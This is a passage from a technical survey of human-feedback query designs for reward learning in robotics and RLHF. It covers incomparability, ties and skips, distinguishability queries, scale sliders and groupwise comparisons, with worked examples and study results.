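- the two are equivalent (indifference)
- none of these applies (incomparability).

People may also find two trajectories incomparable because the question is unclear or information is missing. Drago and colleagues consider only incomparability caused by conflicts between objectives, such as speed and safety.

They cite psychological research that supports the distinction. Tversky and Shafir found in 1992 that people postpone decisions more often when the options conflict, and Dhar found in 1997 that they also do so when the options are similarly attractive. Labellers would probably press a single "can't decide" button in both cases. In a 2022 study by Costa-Gomes and colleagues, people who could postpone a decision made more consistent choices than people who had to choose, perhaps partly because they postponed the hardest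 decisions.

If the program records an incomparable pair as a tie, it learns a trade-off that the labeller never expressed. In the two-car example, it would infer that arriving early exactly makes up for endangering the cyclist.

To avoid this, Drago and colleagues give each trajectory a separate score for each of $d$ objectives. Let $\Delta_i$ be the first trajectory's lead over the second on objective $i$, which is negative if the first is worse. Each possible answer then has a value $h$, and its probability is proportional to $\exp(h)$:

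$$h_{\text{first}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \Delta_i, \qquad h_{\text{second}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \Delta_i,$$

$$h_{\text{indifferent}} = \alpha, \qquad h_{\text{incomparable}} = \beta + \gamma\sqrt{d}\;\mathrm{std}(\Delta).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ represent how readily the labeller gives the last two answers, and $\gamma$ represents how sensitive they are to conflict between objectives. The standard deviation, $\mathrm{std}(\Delta)$, is large when the first trajectory is much better on one objective and much worse on another. The next table applies the model to speed and safety, with $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.7$.

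| First car's lead on speed | First car's lead on safety | First better | Second better | Indifferent | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| 4 | 4 | 94% | under 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 4 | −4 | 2% | 2% | 5% | 92% |

A model with a single reward adds the two leads together. The sum is zero in both the first and last rows, so the model predicts the same answers for two equivalent drives as for a fast, dangerous drive compared with a slow, safe one.

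The extra answer makes the reward harder to fit. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the Bradley-Terry penalty is convex, so a program can improve the fit step by step without getting stuck at a second-best solution. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that handles all four answers sensibly has a convex penalty. An answer of "incomparable" fits equally well whether the first car is faster but more dangerous or slower but safer, so the program may end up with the wrong explanation. Their error bound for this case includes a term that grows with the share of incomparable answers and does not shrink with more data. They give a procedure for finding the best fit with two objectives, but leave the problem open for three.

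Even with unlimited answers, the program can't fully recover the objectives. With two objectives, the answers don't determine which is which or how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the answers equally well. But the program can always recover their sum, so it can still train a policy that gives them equal weight. The designer also has to specify the number of objectives in advance. If the program produces several policies with different trade-offs, someone has to choose between them.

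These results are mathematical, illustrated in a small grid world. They do not show whether people can reliably tell indifference from incomparability, and deciding between the two may itself take effort. A simpler design offers both "about equal" and "can't compare" but fits the reward only to the preferences and ties. The designer can then use the "can't compare" answers to find which trade-offs the labeller needs to think about.

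### Ties and skips that mislead

People differ in how readily they call two clips equal. Under the weak preference model, a labeller with a threshold of 0.5 answers "about equal" on 24% of equally good pairs, while one with a threshold of 2 does so on 76%. At a preference strength of 2, the figures are 11% and 48%. A program that uses a threshold of 1 for both people will treat the second person's "about equal" answers as stronger evidence of equality than they are.

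The program can learn each person's threshold along with their reward. Bıyık and colleagues simulated 100 users with thresholds between 0 and 2 and did not give the program those thresholds. It learned more slowly than when it had them, but still faster than under forced choice.

If a tired labeller answers "about equal" just to finish, the false tie does more harm than an unnecessary skip, because the program uses it as evidence and moves its two reward estimates closer together. A designer can detect false ties by including a few pairs with an obvious answer, such as a crash and a safe arrival, and by checking for ties given before the clips finish playing. A rising share of ties during the session may also mean that the program is choosing closer pairs as it learns, so it's more informative to track the share on a fixed set of pairs, shown in random order.

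Skips can bias the reward model because they remove the pairs closest to the point where the labeller's preference changes. Suppose a labeller with a threshold of 1 skips whenever they would have answered "about equal", and the program fits the Bradley-Terry model to the other answers. At a true preference strength of 1, 81% of those answers favour the better trajectory, so the program estimates a strength of 1.4. It overestimates every strength in the earlier table by 30% to 46%. With one labeller, this mostly rescales the estimates, but it distorts the result when the program combines answers from people who skip at different rates.

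Whether this bias occurs depends on how people decide to skip. In a model that Davidson proposed in 1970, ties do not change the ratio between the probabilities of the other two answers, so discarding ties introduces no bias. Drago and colleagues' model reduces to Davidson's when there is one objective and no "incomparable" answer. To see whether Davidson's model or the threshold model fits better, a designer could give the same pairs to some labellers with a skip button and to others without one. If the labellers who can skip agree more often on the pairs they answer, the threshold model fits better.

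Skips also leave gaps in the data. For the owner who wants a robot to walk at 45 centimetres, heights of 29 and 61 are equally bad. If the owner skips every comparison between those two, the reward model learns from other comparisons that both are worse than 45, but it may still score one far above the other. Answering "about equal" would train the model to bring the two scores closer together.

The gaps also make the reward model look more accurate than it would on all pairs if the designer tests it only on queries that the labeller answered. Skipped queries are therefore worth storing, especially since DAPPER and CLARIFY can learn from them which pairs are hard to compare. The designer can show a random sample of the skipped pairs again, with slower playback or a larger picture, to find out whether the labeller had no preference or just couldn't see the difference.

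## Asking first which of two pairs is easier to compare

A labeller who skips a close pair has still spent time watching it, and the program usually learns nothing from the skip. *Comparing Comparisons* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposed the *distinguishability query*, which shows two pairs of trajectories instead of one and makes some use of the close pair.

1. The program selects four trajectories and arranges them in two pairs.
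2. The labeller watches both pairs and indicates which one is easier to distinguish.
3. The labeller chooses the better trajectory in that pair, and gives no preference on the other.
4. The program records the preference. It also records that preference strength is probably greater in the pair the labeller found easier.

The labeller can therefore leave the harder comparison unanswered, and the program still learns something about it.

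### Four clips of a walking robot

Suppose the owner who wants a robot to walk at a height of 45 centimetres loses one unit of reward for every 4 centimetres the robot is above or below that height. In one pair of clips, the robot walks at 45 and 37 centimetres, so the preference strength is 2. In the other pair, it walks at 49 and 49.8 centimetres, so the strength is 0.2.

If the program asks for two ordinary comparisons, the owner chooses the better clip 88% of the time in the 45–37 pair and 55% of the time in the 49–49.8 pair, which is hardly better than guessing. The owner gets both right 48% of the time.

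To work out what happens with a distinguishability query, we also need the chance that the owner finds the 45–37 pair easier. A simple assumption is that pairs compete on preference strength just as trajectories compete on reward in the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(\text{pair 1 is easier}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-(s_1-s_2)\right)}.$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the preference strengths of the two pairs. The formula is only an illustration, and Feng and colleagues' own model may differ. For strengths of 2 and 0.2, it gives 86%. The owner's four possible answers then have these chances:

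| Easier pair | Preferred clip | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 45 and 37 cm | 45 cm (better) | 76% |
| 45 and 37 cm | 37 cm (worse) | 10% |
| 49 and 49.8 cm | 49 cm (better) | 8% |
| 49 and 49.8 cm | 49.8 cm (worse) | 6% |

The owner's one preference is right 83% of the time. Usually they don't have to guess about the 49–49.8 pair, and the program learns that the difference between 45 and 37 centimetres matters more to them.

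### Two ordinary comparisons are the fair baseline

A fair baseline for this query is two ordinary comparisons. Both designs show four clips and have four possible combinations of answers, so each can provide at most two bits of information. A single ordinary comparison would be a misleading baseline because it shows only two clips and can provide at most one bit.

How close each one gets to that limit depends on what the program already knows. The table applies the illustrative model to four situations.

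| Preference strengths | What the program does not know | Two ordinary comparisons (bits) | One distinguishability query (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0.2 | Which clips are better, and which pair has the stronger preference | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| 2 and 0.2 | Which clips are better | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| 3 and 3 | Which clips are better | 1.45 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | Which clips are better | 0.01 | under 0.01 |

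The distinguishability query has the advantage only in the top row. There, one answer to each ordinary comparison gives no information about which preference is stronger. The program starts with no information about which clip is better, so it assigns "left" a probability of one half whether the preference is strong or weak. It could estimate the strengths by repeating both comparisons, but a standard statistical test would need roughly 37 answers on each pair to distinguish a preference of 88% from one of 55%.

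If the program has already determined which preference is stronger, the labeller's judgement of which pair is easier adds no information. When both pairs are easy, the query also misses a good answer, because the labeller could have given a reliable preference on each pair but is asked for only one. When the options within both pairs are close, the labeller has to choose between two hard comparisons and then guess.

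The advantage in the top row also depends on how well people judge which pair is easier to compare. If the labeller picks the pair with the stronger preference less than about 72% of the time, two ordinary comparisons provide more information.

A designer who has shown four clips could ask which pair is easier to compare and also which clip is better in each pair. In the top row, asking all three questions would raise the information gain from 0.82 to 0.89 bits. Feng and colleagues' design omits the harder comparison, which spares the labeller effort but loses those 0.07 bits. That seems a good trade here, but it would be a poor one if both pairs were easy.

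### From an order to a scale

An *ordinal* reward only ranks trajectories, while a *cardinal* reward, called cardinal utility in economics, also captures how far apart they are. Feng and colleagues connect their query to cardinal utility because it requires people to compare differences.

Suppose a labeller prefers clip $X$ to $Y$ and $Y$ to $Z$. Rewards of 10, 9 and 0 fit these answers, and so do 10, 1 and 0. If the labeller then finds $Y$ and $Z$ easier to compare than $X$ and $Y$, 10, 1 and 0 no longer fit. With $X$ fixed at 10 and $Z$ at 0, $Y$ must be worth more than 5.

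Further queries can narrow down where $Y$ lies. The program might find a clip $M$ that is as easy for the labeller to compare with $X$ as with $Z$, which puts $M$ at 5. A clip halfway between $M$ and $X$ is then at 7.5, and the program can ask whether $Y$ is better or worse than that clip. Each such step halves the range in which $Y$ can lie.

Kaufmann and colleagues' ResponseRank paper cites a 1955 proof by Suppes and Winet that ordering differences in utility by size is enough to determine a cardinal utility, apart from its zero point and unit. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zero points and units, but the larger of two temperature differences is the same on both scales.

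The proof relies on several conditions:

- There are enough items to find approximate midpoints such as $M$.
- Differences add up consistently, so that the difference between $X$ and $Z$ is the sum of the differences between $X$ and $Y$ and between $Y$ and $Z$.
- No difference is infinitely larger than another.
- People's answers reflect the true order of the differences.

A robot with 25 postures offers few exact midpoints, so its rewards would be determined only approximately. Someone who would not accept an injury for any gain in speed violates the condition that rules out infinitely large differences. The condition about people's answers is the most doubtful, because it requires "easier" to mean "a stronger preference".

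Error rates in ordinary comparisons can also reveal preference strength, but Kaufmann and colleagues point out that this is difficult when people make each comparison only once, as is typical. Response times may also reveal preference strength.

### Why the size of a preference matters under risk

If each of a robot's actions always has the same result, the robot only needs to know which result is best. When results are uncertain, it also needs to know how much better one result is than another.

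Suppose a robot can carry drinks across a room quickly or slowly. It spills them one time in ten when it goes quickly and never when it goes slowly. The owner prefers a quick delivery to a slow one and a slow delivery to a spill.

Let a quick delivery be worth 10 and a spill 0. Going quickly is then worth $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 0 = 9$ on average. If the owner values a slow delivery at 9.5, the robot should go slowly, and if they value it at 5, it should go quickly. Both values fit the owner's order of preference, so no number of error-free comparisons between these three results could determine which speed the robot should choose.

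A distinguishability query could ask the owner whether it is easier to compare the quick delivery with the slow one or the slow one with the spill. If the slow delivery and the spill are easier to compare, the slow delivery is worth more than 5, the midpoint between the spill and the quick delivery. That would be enough to choose the slow delivery if going quickly spilled the drinks half the time. If the risk were one in ten, the robot should go slowly only if the owner's preference for a slow delivery over a spill is more than nine times as strong as their preference for a quick delivery over a slow one. Finding out whether it is that strong takes more queries, using clips of outcomes that fall between these in value.

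Preference strength can also help when results are certain. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of someone who strongly prefers $A$ to $C$ but only slightly prefers $A$ to $B$. The program can infer without asking that this person prefers $B$ to $C$.

It is less clear how much this improves a trained agent. In three of Kaufmann and colleagues' four simulated robot and driving tasks, agents trained with preference strengths from the true reward earned more reward than agents trained on choices alone. But with only five runs per method, the differences often fell within the margin of error. Each reward model had 5,000 queries, and preference strength might help more with fewer. The robot tasks also involve little chance, and preference strength should matter more in tasks that involve more of it.

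### Fitting the reward model

According to Kaufmann and colleagues, whose paper shares two authors with *Comparing Comparisons*, Feng and colleagues fit the reward model with a composite pairwise loss, which is a penalty with several parts that compares two things at a time. ResponseRank instead ranks a whole group of comparisons together.

A loss of this kind could look as follows, again as an illustration. Let $x$ be the reward model's score for the clip the labeller chose minus its score for the clip they rejected. Let $y$ be the difference between the scores in the harder pair, and let $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+\exp(-z))$. The penalty for one answer is

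$$L = -\ln \sigma(x) - \ln \sigma\left(x-|y|\right).$$

The $-\ln \sigma(x)$ part is the ordinary Bradley-Terry penalty for the stated preference. The other part is large when the model predicts a stronger preference in the pair that the labeller found harder. For example, if the model predicts a strength of 1 in the easier pair and 1.5 in the harder one, the penalties are 0.31 for the preference and 0.97 for the judgement of ease. Swapping the two predictions lowers the penalties to 0.20 and 0.47.

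The formula uses the absolute value $|y|$ because the labeller did not say which clip in the harder pair was better. Fitting therefore moves that pair's scores closer together but does not favour either clip. Choosing a pair as harder is weaker evidence that its clips are equal than answering "about equal", because the labeller may still strongly prefer one of them, as long as their preference in the easier pair is stronger.

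When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, this penalty is convex, like that of the Bradley-Terry model.

### Choosing two pairs at once

Selecting good queries is harder when the program has to choose pairs of pairs instead of single pairs. With 100 clips, there are 4,950 pairs and about 12 million pairs of pairs. With 1,000 clips, there are more than 100 billion pairs of pairs, too many for a program to score after every answer.

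Feng and colleagues developed an efficient method for selecting queries that aims to better balance informativeness and ease. As with ordinary comparisons, the easiest queries can be uninformative. If one pair shows a crash and a safe arrival and the other shows two identical clips, the program can predict which pair the person will find easier to compare and which clip in that pair they will prefer.

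Information gain, calculated over all four possible answers, can achieve this balance. For instance, the program may be unsure whether the owner cares more about the robot's height or its tilt. One pair could show robots that differ only in height, and the other pair robots that differ only in tilt. If the owner cares about one feature and hardly notices the other, the choice between the pairs is easy for them and informative for the program.

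A designer could save computation by first making a shortlist of pairs and combining only those. A shortlist of 200 pairs gives 19,900 combinations of two, which a program can score quickly if it already has the reward predictions for each clip.

### What the experiments establish

Feng and colleagues report that, in experiments on standard benchmarks, the method showed potential to learn faster from less data. The benefit was greatest in classical control, small textbook problems such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, for which they consider preference strength critical. According to the plain-language summary of *Comparing Comparisons*, the tests also included robots that learned to move or handle objects, and the system learned faster than previous methods.

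Claims about ease are weaker. The abstract claims "improved user-friendliness" but states only that the query "is expected to reduce the cognitive load on the labeler". The workshop version, which Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2024) presented a year earlier, states the same expectation. The plain-language summary goes further, describing the questions as easier for people to answer. Neither the abstract nor the summary gives figures for individual tasks or names the comparison methods. Neither mentions human participants, answer times or a measure of load, so it is safer to treat a lower load as a hypothesis when designing questions.

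Even a large saving in queries could overstate the benefit to human labellers. A simulated labeller can calculate both preference strengths exactly and report the larger one. A distinguishability query also has twice as many clips and twice as many possible bits as an ordinary comparison. If a benchmark counts the two as equal, halving the number of queries would save no viewing time.

### Which character is easier to read?

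In *Active Classification with Uncertainty Comparison Queries*, Cui and Sato (2020) asked people a similar question about handwriting, namely which of two images was easier to recognise. The goal was to sort items into two classes without asking anyone to name an item's class.

In earlier methods, people judged which of two items looked more like a given class. With enough of these answers, a program could rank all the items, but it still needed some ordinary labels to find the boundary between the classes. Cui and Sato found this boundary with *uncertainty comparison queries*, in which people judge which of two items is harder to classify.

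1. The program uses these queries to find a small group of the hardest items. They should lie close to the boundary.
2. It compares every other item with those in the group, asking which looks more like the given class.
3. It assigns each item to a class by majority vote.

In simulations with eight sets of images, each question got one answer, and 40% of the answers were wrong. With 35 items in the boundary group, the program still labelled 76% to 82% of the images correctly.

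A distinguishability query asks which of two pairs of trajectories is easier to compare, which amounts to asking which pair is easier to classify as "left is better" or "right is better". The boundary between these classes is a preference strength of zero, so the pair closer to zero is harder to classify. Cui and Sato used answers about which item is harder to classify to find the boundary, while Feng and colleagues use them to estimate distances from it.

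Cui and Sato also tested whether people found their question easier than ordinary labelling. Fifty people looked at 42 pairs of handwritten images, each showing one of two similar characters in an old cursive Japanese script. They named the characters, chose the image that was easier to read, and rated how difficult choosing was compared with naming, on a scale from 1 (easier) through 3 (the same) to 5 (more difficult).

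| Images in the pair | Number of pairs | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Both easy to read | 12 | 2.57 |
| One easy, one difficult | 25 | 2.82 |
| Both difficult | 5 | 2.84 |
| All pairs | 42 | 2.75 |

Choosing was easier on average, but only by a quarter of a point. The difference was largest when both images were easy to read, which is when people least needed help. It was not statistically significant when both were difficult. The tests for each type of pair also treat all ratings as independent, although each person gave 42, so the evidence is weaker than the published p-values suggest.

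Participants' comments suggest a possible reason. Some said choosing was quick and intuitive when they could read at least one of the characters. In another part of the study, participants had the most difficulty when both images were hard to read.

The study also shows that many items may be equally easy. In one test, Cui and Sato calculated the difficulty of each image from how much 20 people agreed on its label. By this measure, 64% of the comparisons were ties. Ties are also likely with trajectories when the program selects two clear pairs, and the labeller's choice between them may then be arbitrary. Offering an "equally easy" answer would keep those choices out of the data.

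These results are encouraging for distinguishability queries, but they concern still images that a person can take in at a glance. Someone comparing two pairs of trajectories has to watch four clips and judge how the two clips in each pair relate.

### Does the labeller really get to skip a comparison?

People have to view at least as much to answer a distinguishability query as to answer two ordinary comparisons. Any saving must therefore come from the judging, and it depends on how people decide which pair is easier.

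Labellers may be able to tell at a glance which pair is easier to compare. If the first pair shows a robot falling over in one clip and walking normally in the other, the labeller doesn't have to study the second pair for long to know that it is harder. But labellers may also have to try both comparisons first, which means doing all the work of two ordinary comparisons and then deciding which was easier. Kaufmann and colleagues describe this as explicit metacognition, meaning that people have to judge their own thinking.

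Under the drift-diffusion model, with preference strengths of 2 and 0.2, someone who works through both comparisons needs about 1.76 times the longest average decision time. Someone who notices immediately which pair is easier needs only 0.76 times that.

How long a distinguishability query can reasonably take depends on how much information it provides. At the pace of Kadokawa and colleagues' participants, two ordinary comparisons take about 14 seconds. In the top row of the information table, a distinguishability query that took 24 seconds would provide as much information per second as two comparisons. In the row where the stronger preference is already known, it would have to take less than 12 seconds.

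Having to remember the clips could add to the effort. Few people can follow four moving clips at once, so labellers will probably watch one pair and then the other. They may forget details of the first pair by the time they judge the second, and they may be biased towards calling the last pair they saw easier. A designer can let all the clips loop, or draw each trajectory as a line on a still picture, as Tung and colleagues did for ordinary comparisons. If the designer randomises the order and labellers still call the second pair easier much more than half the time, the order is affecting their answers.

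Letting the two pairs share a clip also reduces viewing. The drinks example needs only three clips, because the slow delivery appears in both pairs. This cuts viewing by a quarter and leaves less to remember.

### Judging difference is harder than judging similarity

The wording of the question may matter too. "Which pair is easier to distinguish?" prompts people to look for the larger difference, and psychologists have found that differences are harder to judge than similarities. *Cognitive complexity explains processing asymmetry in judgments of similarity versus difference* (Ichien, Lin and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier evidence, including a 2016 study by Hochmann, Mody and Carey. In that study, people saw an object in a middle box and had to choose between the boxes on either side. They were slower and less accurate at finding a different object than at finding the same one. One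 explanation is that people understand "different" as "not the same", and the negation takes an extra step.

Ichien and colleagues tested how asking about similarity or difference affects what people notice. They showed 184 students a standard item with two options below it. Some students chose the option that was more similar to the standard, and others chose the one that was more different. The options could resemble the standard in their features or in how their parts were related. For example, "butterfly and wing" has similar features to the word pair "bee and hive", because all four words have to do with gardens. "Plane and airport" has the same relation as "bee and hive", because a plane is found at an airport as a bee is found in a hive.

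The students found it harder to detect a difference in relations than a similarity. When either option was a reasonable choice, they gave relations less weight when judging difference than when judging similarity. The researchers found the same tendency in an experiment with short stories.

Two robot clips can differ in a feature, such as the height of the body, or in a relation, such as whether the gripper opens before or after the cup touches the table. The relation may matter far more. If people respond to trajectories as the students did to words and shapes, a labeller looking for the larger difference may notice the height but miss the timing.

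The evidence is indirect because the students judged how alike things were, not how easy it was to choose between them. A designer can test the wording in a pilot study by asking some labellers, "In which pair are the two clips closer to equally good?" and then asking which clip they prefer in the other pair. This collects the same information as asking which pair is easier to compare, but the question is about similarity. It might not be easier overall, because the labeller then has to switch to the pair they didn't choose.

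### Easier to judge, or just easier to see?

The most serious risk is that labellers will choose the pair whose items look more different instead of the pair in which they have the stronger preference. The descriptions of Feng and colleagues' query can be read either way. The labeller indicates which pair is "easier to distinguish" in the 2025 abstract, "easier to compare" in the workshop version, and "easier to judge" in the plain-language summary.

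The owner of the walking robot can easily tell heights of 29 and 61 centimetres apart but finds them equally bad. Suppose the program shows that pair alongside a pair with heights of 45 and 41 centimetres, for which the owner's preference strength is 1. Suppose also that the striking contrast between the crouching robot and the tall one makes the 29–61 pair seem as easy as a preference strength of 2 would. Under the illustrative model, the owner then picks the 29–61 pair as easier 73% of the time. The program infers that one of those heights is probably much better than the other, even though the owner is equally likely to choose either.

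Two ordinary comparisons would do less damage. The owner would still guess on the 29–61 pair, but over many queries the guesses would favour each height about equally often. A bias towards visual contrast doesn't average out, so more answers make the program more confident that the preference is strong.

The opposite error can occur when an important difference is hard to see. If the owner can't see the gap between the gripper and the wine glass, they will call the other pair easier, and the program will lower its estimate of how bad it is to knock the glass. A pair can also be hard to compare because it involves a trade-off, such as speed against a cyclist's safety. The labeller may feel strongly about both sides, but the program would infer that the choice matters little.

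*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) makes a distinction that helps to explain these errors. A labeller's *deliberative reward* is how they would evaluate a trajectory after taking in everything relevant, but their actual answers also depend on what caught their attention. An ordinary comparison at least requires the labeller to think about which clip is better. In a distinguishability query, they can judge which pair is easier to compare before thinking about value at all, and the query saves the most effort when they do. Answering at a glance makes the query quick, but also prone to these errors.

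To reduce the risk, the designer can word the question in terms of value, such as "For which pair is it easier to say which clip is *better*?" They can also limit differences that don't matter, as DAPPER does by making all its robots walk straight ahead at the same speed. Another precaution is to include test queries in which the clips in one pair look very different but are equally good, while those in the other look similar but one is clearly better. If labellers often choose the first kind of pair as easier, the designer should not use their answers about ease as evidence of preference strength when training the reward model, but can still use their preferences within the chosen pairs as ordinary comparisons.

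## Asking for rankings, ratings or descriptions instead of one choice

Designers can use a distinguishability query to find out how strong a preference is by asking people which of two comparisons is easier. They can also ask for the strength directly or change the question in other ways.

| Format | What the labeller does | What the program receives |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Puts several clips in order | A preference for every pair of clips |
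| Rating | Scores each clip separately | A number for each clip |
| Scale feedback | Moves a slider towards the better of two clips | A preference and its strength |
| Groupwise comparison | Chooses between two groups of clips | One preference between groups, or several between clips |
| Natural language feedback | Describes what the robot should do differently | Text that the program has to interpret |

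Most of these formats can provide more information than a single choice, but they change how much the labeller has to watch, remember and judge.

### Rankings and ratings

Ranking four clips can provide up to 4.6 bits of information, because there are 24 possible orders, while two pairwise comparisons of the same clips provide at most two bits. The program can split the ranking into six pairwise preferences or fit it as a whole with the Plackett-Luce model. According to *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a paper on comparing chatbot answers, OpenAI got more pairs for InstructGPT and GPT-4 by having labellers rank all the answers to a prompt.

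However, the labeller has to keep all four clips in mind and compare the close pairs as well as the easy ones. Suppose the owner who wants a robot to walk at 45 centimetres ranks clips at 45, 37, 29 and 28.5 centimetres. The first two places are fairly easy, but the owner has to guess the order of the last two unless the interface allows ties.

Ratings let the labeller think about one clip at a time, but they have to use the scale consistently throughout the session. Someone who gives the first decent walk a 6 out of 7 has only one higher rating left for all the better ones.

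Ratings and choices can also lead to different conclusions. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both for 500 pairs of answers written by a language model. Thirteen people rated the answers from 1 to 7, and 13 others chose between the two answers in each pair or called them equal. The preferences implied by the ratings differed from the choices 58% of the time.

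Different people rated and chose, so the 58% figure doesn't mean that people contradicted themselves that often. Both formats also allow ties, which creates more ways to disagree. Disagreements were more common when people saw the two answers as close in quality. People also seemed to use different criteria in each format, giving higher ratings to answers packed with information but putting more weight on accuracy when choosing.

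The format also affected which model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices, then used each to select the best of several answers. When people judged the results by choosing, the model trained on choices had an advantage of 11.2% over the original language model, and the one trained on ratings had 5.3%. When people judged by rating, the model trained on choices had an advantage of 4% and the one trained on ratings had 5%. A test that uses only one format can therefore favour the method trained on that format.

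### Scale feedback: how much better?

In scale feedback, the labeller watches two clips and moves a slider towards the better one. The middle means no preference, and either end means a strong preference. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, model the position of the slider as

$$\psi = \frac{R(A)-R(B)}{g},$$

cut off at 1 and −1. Here $g$ is the reward difference at which the labeller moves the slider all the way to one end. Some people go to the end for a modest difference and others hardly ever do, so the program estimates $g$ along with the reward. It also assumes that the labeller places the slider with some random error.

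The slider can quickly measure how far apart trajectories are in value. In the earlier example, clip $Y$ lies somewhere between $X$ at 10 and $Z$ at 0. If the labeller moves the slider a quarter of the way towards $X$ when comparing $X$ with $Y$, and three quarters of the way towards $Y$ when comparing $Y$ with $Z$, then $Y$ is worth 7.5.

The slider in the user studies had 21 positions, which could provide up to 4.4 bits, compared with 1.6 bits for the three answers of a weak preference query. But people are unlikely to place the slider that precisely. After pilot trials, the researchers assumed an error with a standard deviation of 0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1. If every slider position is equally likely beforehand, this error reduces the information to about 0.9 bits. A weak preference query with the same error provides about 0.7 bits, so the slider's advantage is much smaller than its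 21 positions suggest.

Wilde and colleagues ran two online studies in which people trained a Fetch robot to serve a drink the way they liked. Participants considered which drink the robot served, how fast and how high it moved, the orientation of a pan in front of it, and whether the drink passed over or behind that pan. Each participant used both formats and answered ten queries in each. The first study had 18 participants and used random queries, and the second had 14 and used queries chosen by information gain.

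In both studies, the program predicted ten further answers better after learning from the slider than from weak preference queries (p < 0.001), but in the main test those answers were also slider positions, which probably favoured the slider. Participants also watched the best trajectory under each learned reward and rated how well it fitted their preferences. These ratings did not differ significantly between the formats. Weak preference queries scored slightly higher in the first study and slightly lower in the second.

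Wilde and colleagues report that participants found weak preference queries slightly but consistently easier than the slider (p < 0.01). Participants also did not find the slider significantly more expressive, although Bıyık's doctoral thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), presents scale questions as a more expressive kind of feedback.

A designer could offer the slider only when preference strength matters, for example when a robot must trade off fast delivery against the risk of a spill. These studies give little reason to ask for the extra judgement when the goal is only to find the best of a few behaviours.

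### Comparing one group with another

A single trajectory can misrepresent the policy that produced it. A usually careful robot may pass close to a chair because the room is narrow, while a careless one may keep its distance only because it has plenty of space. Showing several trajectories from each policy makes the typical difference easier to see.

Suppose one robot stays 60 centimetres from the furniture on average and another stays 40 centimetres away. Each robot's distance varies from trip to trip with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. If the labeller sees one trip by each robot, the more careful robot will come closer to the furniture than the other about 24% of the time. Averaged over two trips by each robot, this falls to 16%, and over five trips to 6%.

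*Promptable Behaviors* (Hwang, Weihs and colleagues, 2023) used this idea to personalise a robot that searches simulated houses for an object. The robot's reward is a weighted sum of five objectives: saving time, taking a short path, exploring the house, seeing many objects and staying safe. The researchers trained one policy that can follow any set of weights. For each query, the program picks two sets of weights, generates a group of trajectories with each, and asks the user which group they prefer. The answer rules out weights that would favour the other group.

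The researchers described five scenarios, such as searching quietly while a child sleeps, and compared several ways of learning the weights for each. They compared the learned weights with weights chosen by experts using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two sets are in the same proportions. They also showed people a scenario with two trajectories, one of them made for that scenario, and counted how often people preferred that one, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

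| Feedback | Answers | Trajectories viewed | Match with experts' weights | Right trajectory preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of single trajectories | 50 | 100 | 0.358 | 55.2% |
| Groups of two | 25 | 100 | 0.935 | 65.0% |
| Groups of five | 10 | 100 | 0.862 | 58.8% |
| One written instruction | 1 | None | 0.614 | 60.0% |

The first three rows can be compared fairly because each involves viewing 100 trajectories. Groups of two did best on both measures. Ordinary comparisons needed 500 answers to reach a match of 0.897, still slightly below what groups of two achieved with 25.

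Groups of five need only ten answers, but the labeller has to watch ten trajectories before each one. Hwang and colleagues argue that people will find groups less ambiguous, and the arithmetic above supports this. However, the table measures what the program learned, not how much effort people needed. The method also requires a policy that can produce several trajectories with the same weights. If a group mixes careful and careless behaviour, adding trajectories will not make the difference clearer.

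### A screen for comparing groups

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lets the labeller assemble the groups of clips to compare. The program sorts clips of the agent's recent behaviour by similarity and draws them as a ring-shaped chart. The labeller clicks an outer section of the ring to select a family of similar clips, or an inner section to select a single clip. A second part of the screen plays the two selected groups side by side. The labeller can remove a clip that doesn't belong or move it to the other group before choosing the better group.

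The program turns each answer into several pairwise preferences. It draws only as many pairs as there are clips in the larger group, and every clip appears at least once. Two groups of eight therefore produce eight preferences. The researchers first tried using all 64 possible pairs, but the robots often got stuck with mediocre behaviour.

The program also suggests groups to compare. It favours groups of similar size where several reward models disagree about the difference between the groups but agree about the clips within each. Lines across the chart show these suggestions and past comparisons.

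Ten people with at least a year's experience in reinforcement learning tested the groupwise screen on a simulated hopping robot. After 30 minutes of training, they spent 21 minutes giving feedback with it and 21 minutes with an ordinary pairwise screen, in varying order. The instructions were nearly the same as those for the hopping robot in Christiano and colleagues' study.

| Measure | Groupwise | Pairwise |
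|---|---|---|
| Average reward of the trained policy | 1,043 | 648 |
| Preferences that contradicted the true reward | 10.8% | 12.8% |
| Preferences for every 100 given pairwise | 187 | 100 |
| Easier to use | | Yes |
| More efficient and more useful | Yes | |

Out of every 100 preferences collected with the pairwise screen, 87 were correct. In the time it took to collect those 100, the groupwise screen produced about 167 correct preferences. The groupwise preferences are less independent than separate judgements, because one mistaken group choice can add several wrong preferences to the data.

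The groupwise policy was better for seven of the ten participants. The researchers do not claim that the difference in reward is statistically significant, and if each method had an equal chance of doing better for each participant, the groupwise policy would still win for at least seven of them 17% of the time. The participant who trained the best policy of all with groups said the pairwise screen was less mentally demanding. Another said comparing groups takes several rounds to get used to.

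In a simulation by Kompatscher and colleagues that limited every method to the same number of preferences, group queries chosen by the program did worse than ordinary pairs. Groups chosen by the simulated labeller did somewhat better than pairs, though not significantly. Asking about groups may therefore help mainly by producing more preferences, unless the labeller also chooses useful groups. The simulated labeller had an advantage over a person looking at a chart, because it chose groups using their true average rewards.

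The researchers recommend the screen for trained, attentive labellers and fewer than 200 behaviours at a time. Someone who selects large groups carelessly can add many wrong preferences quickly.

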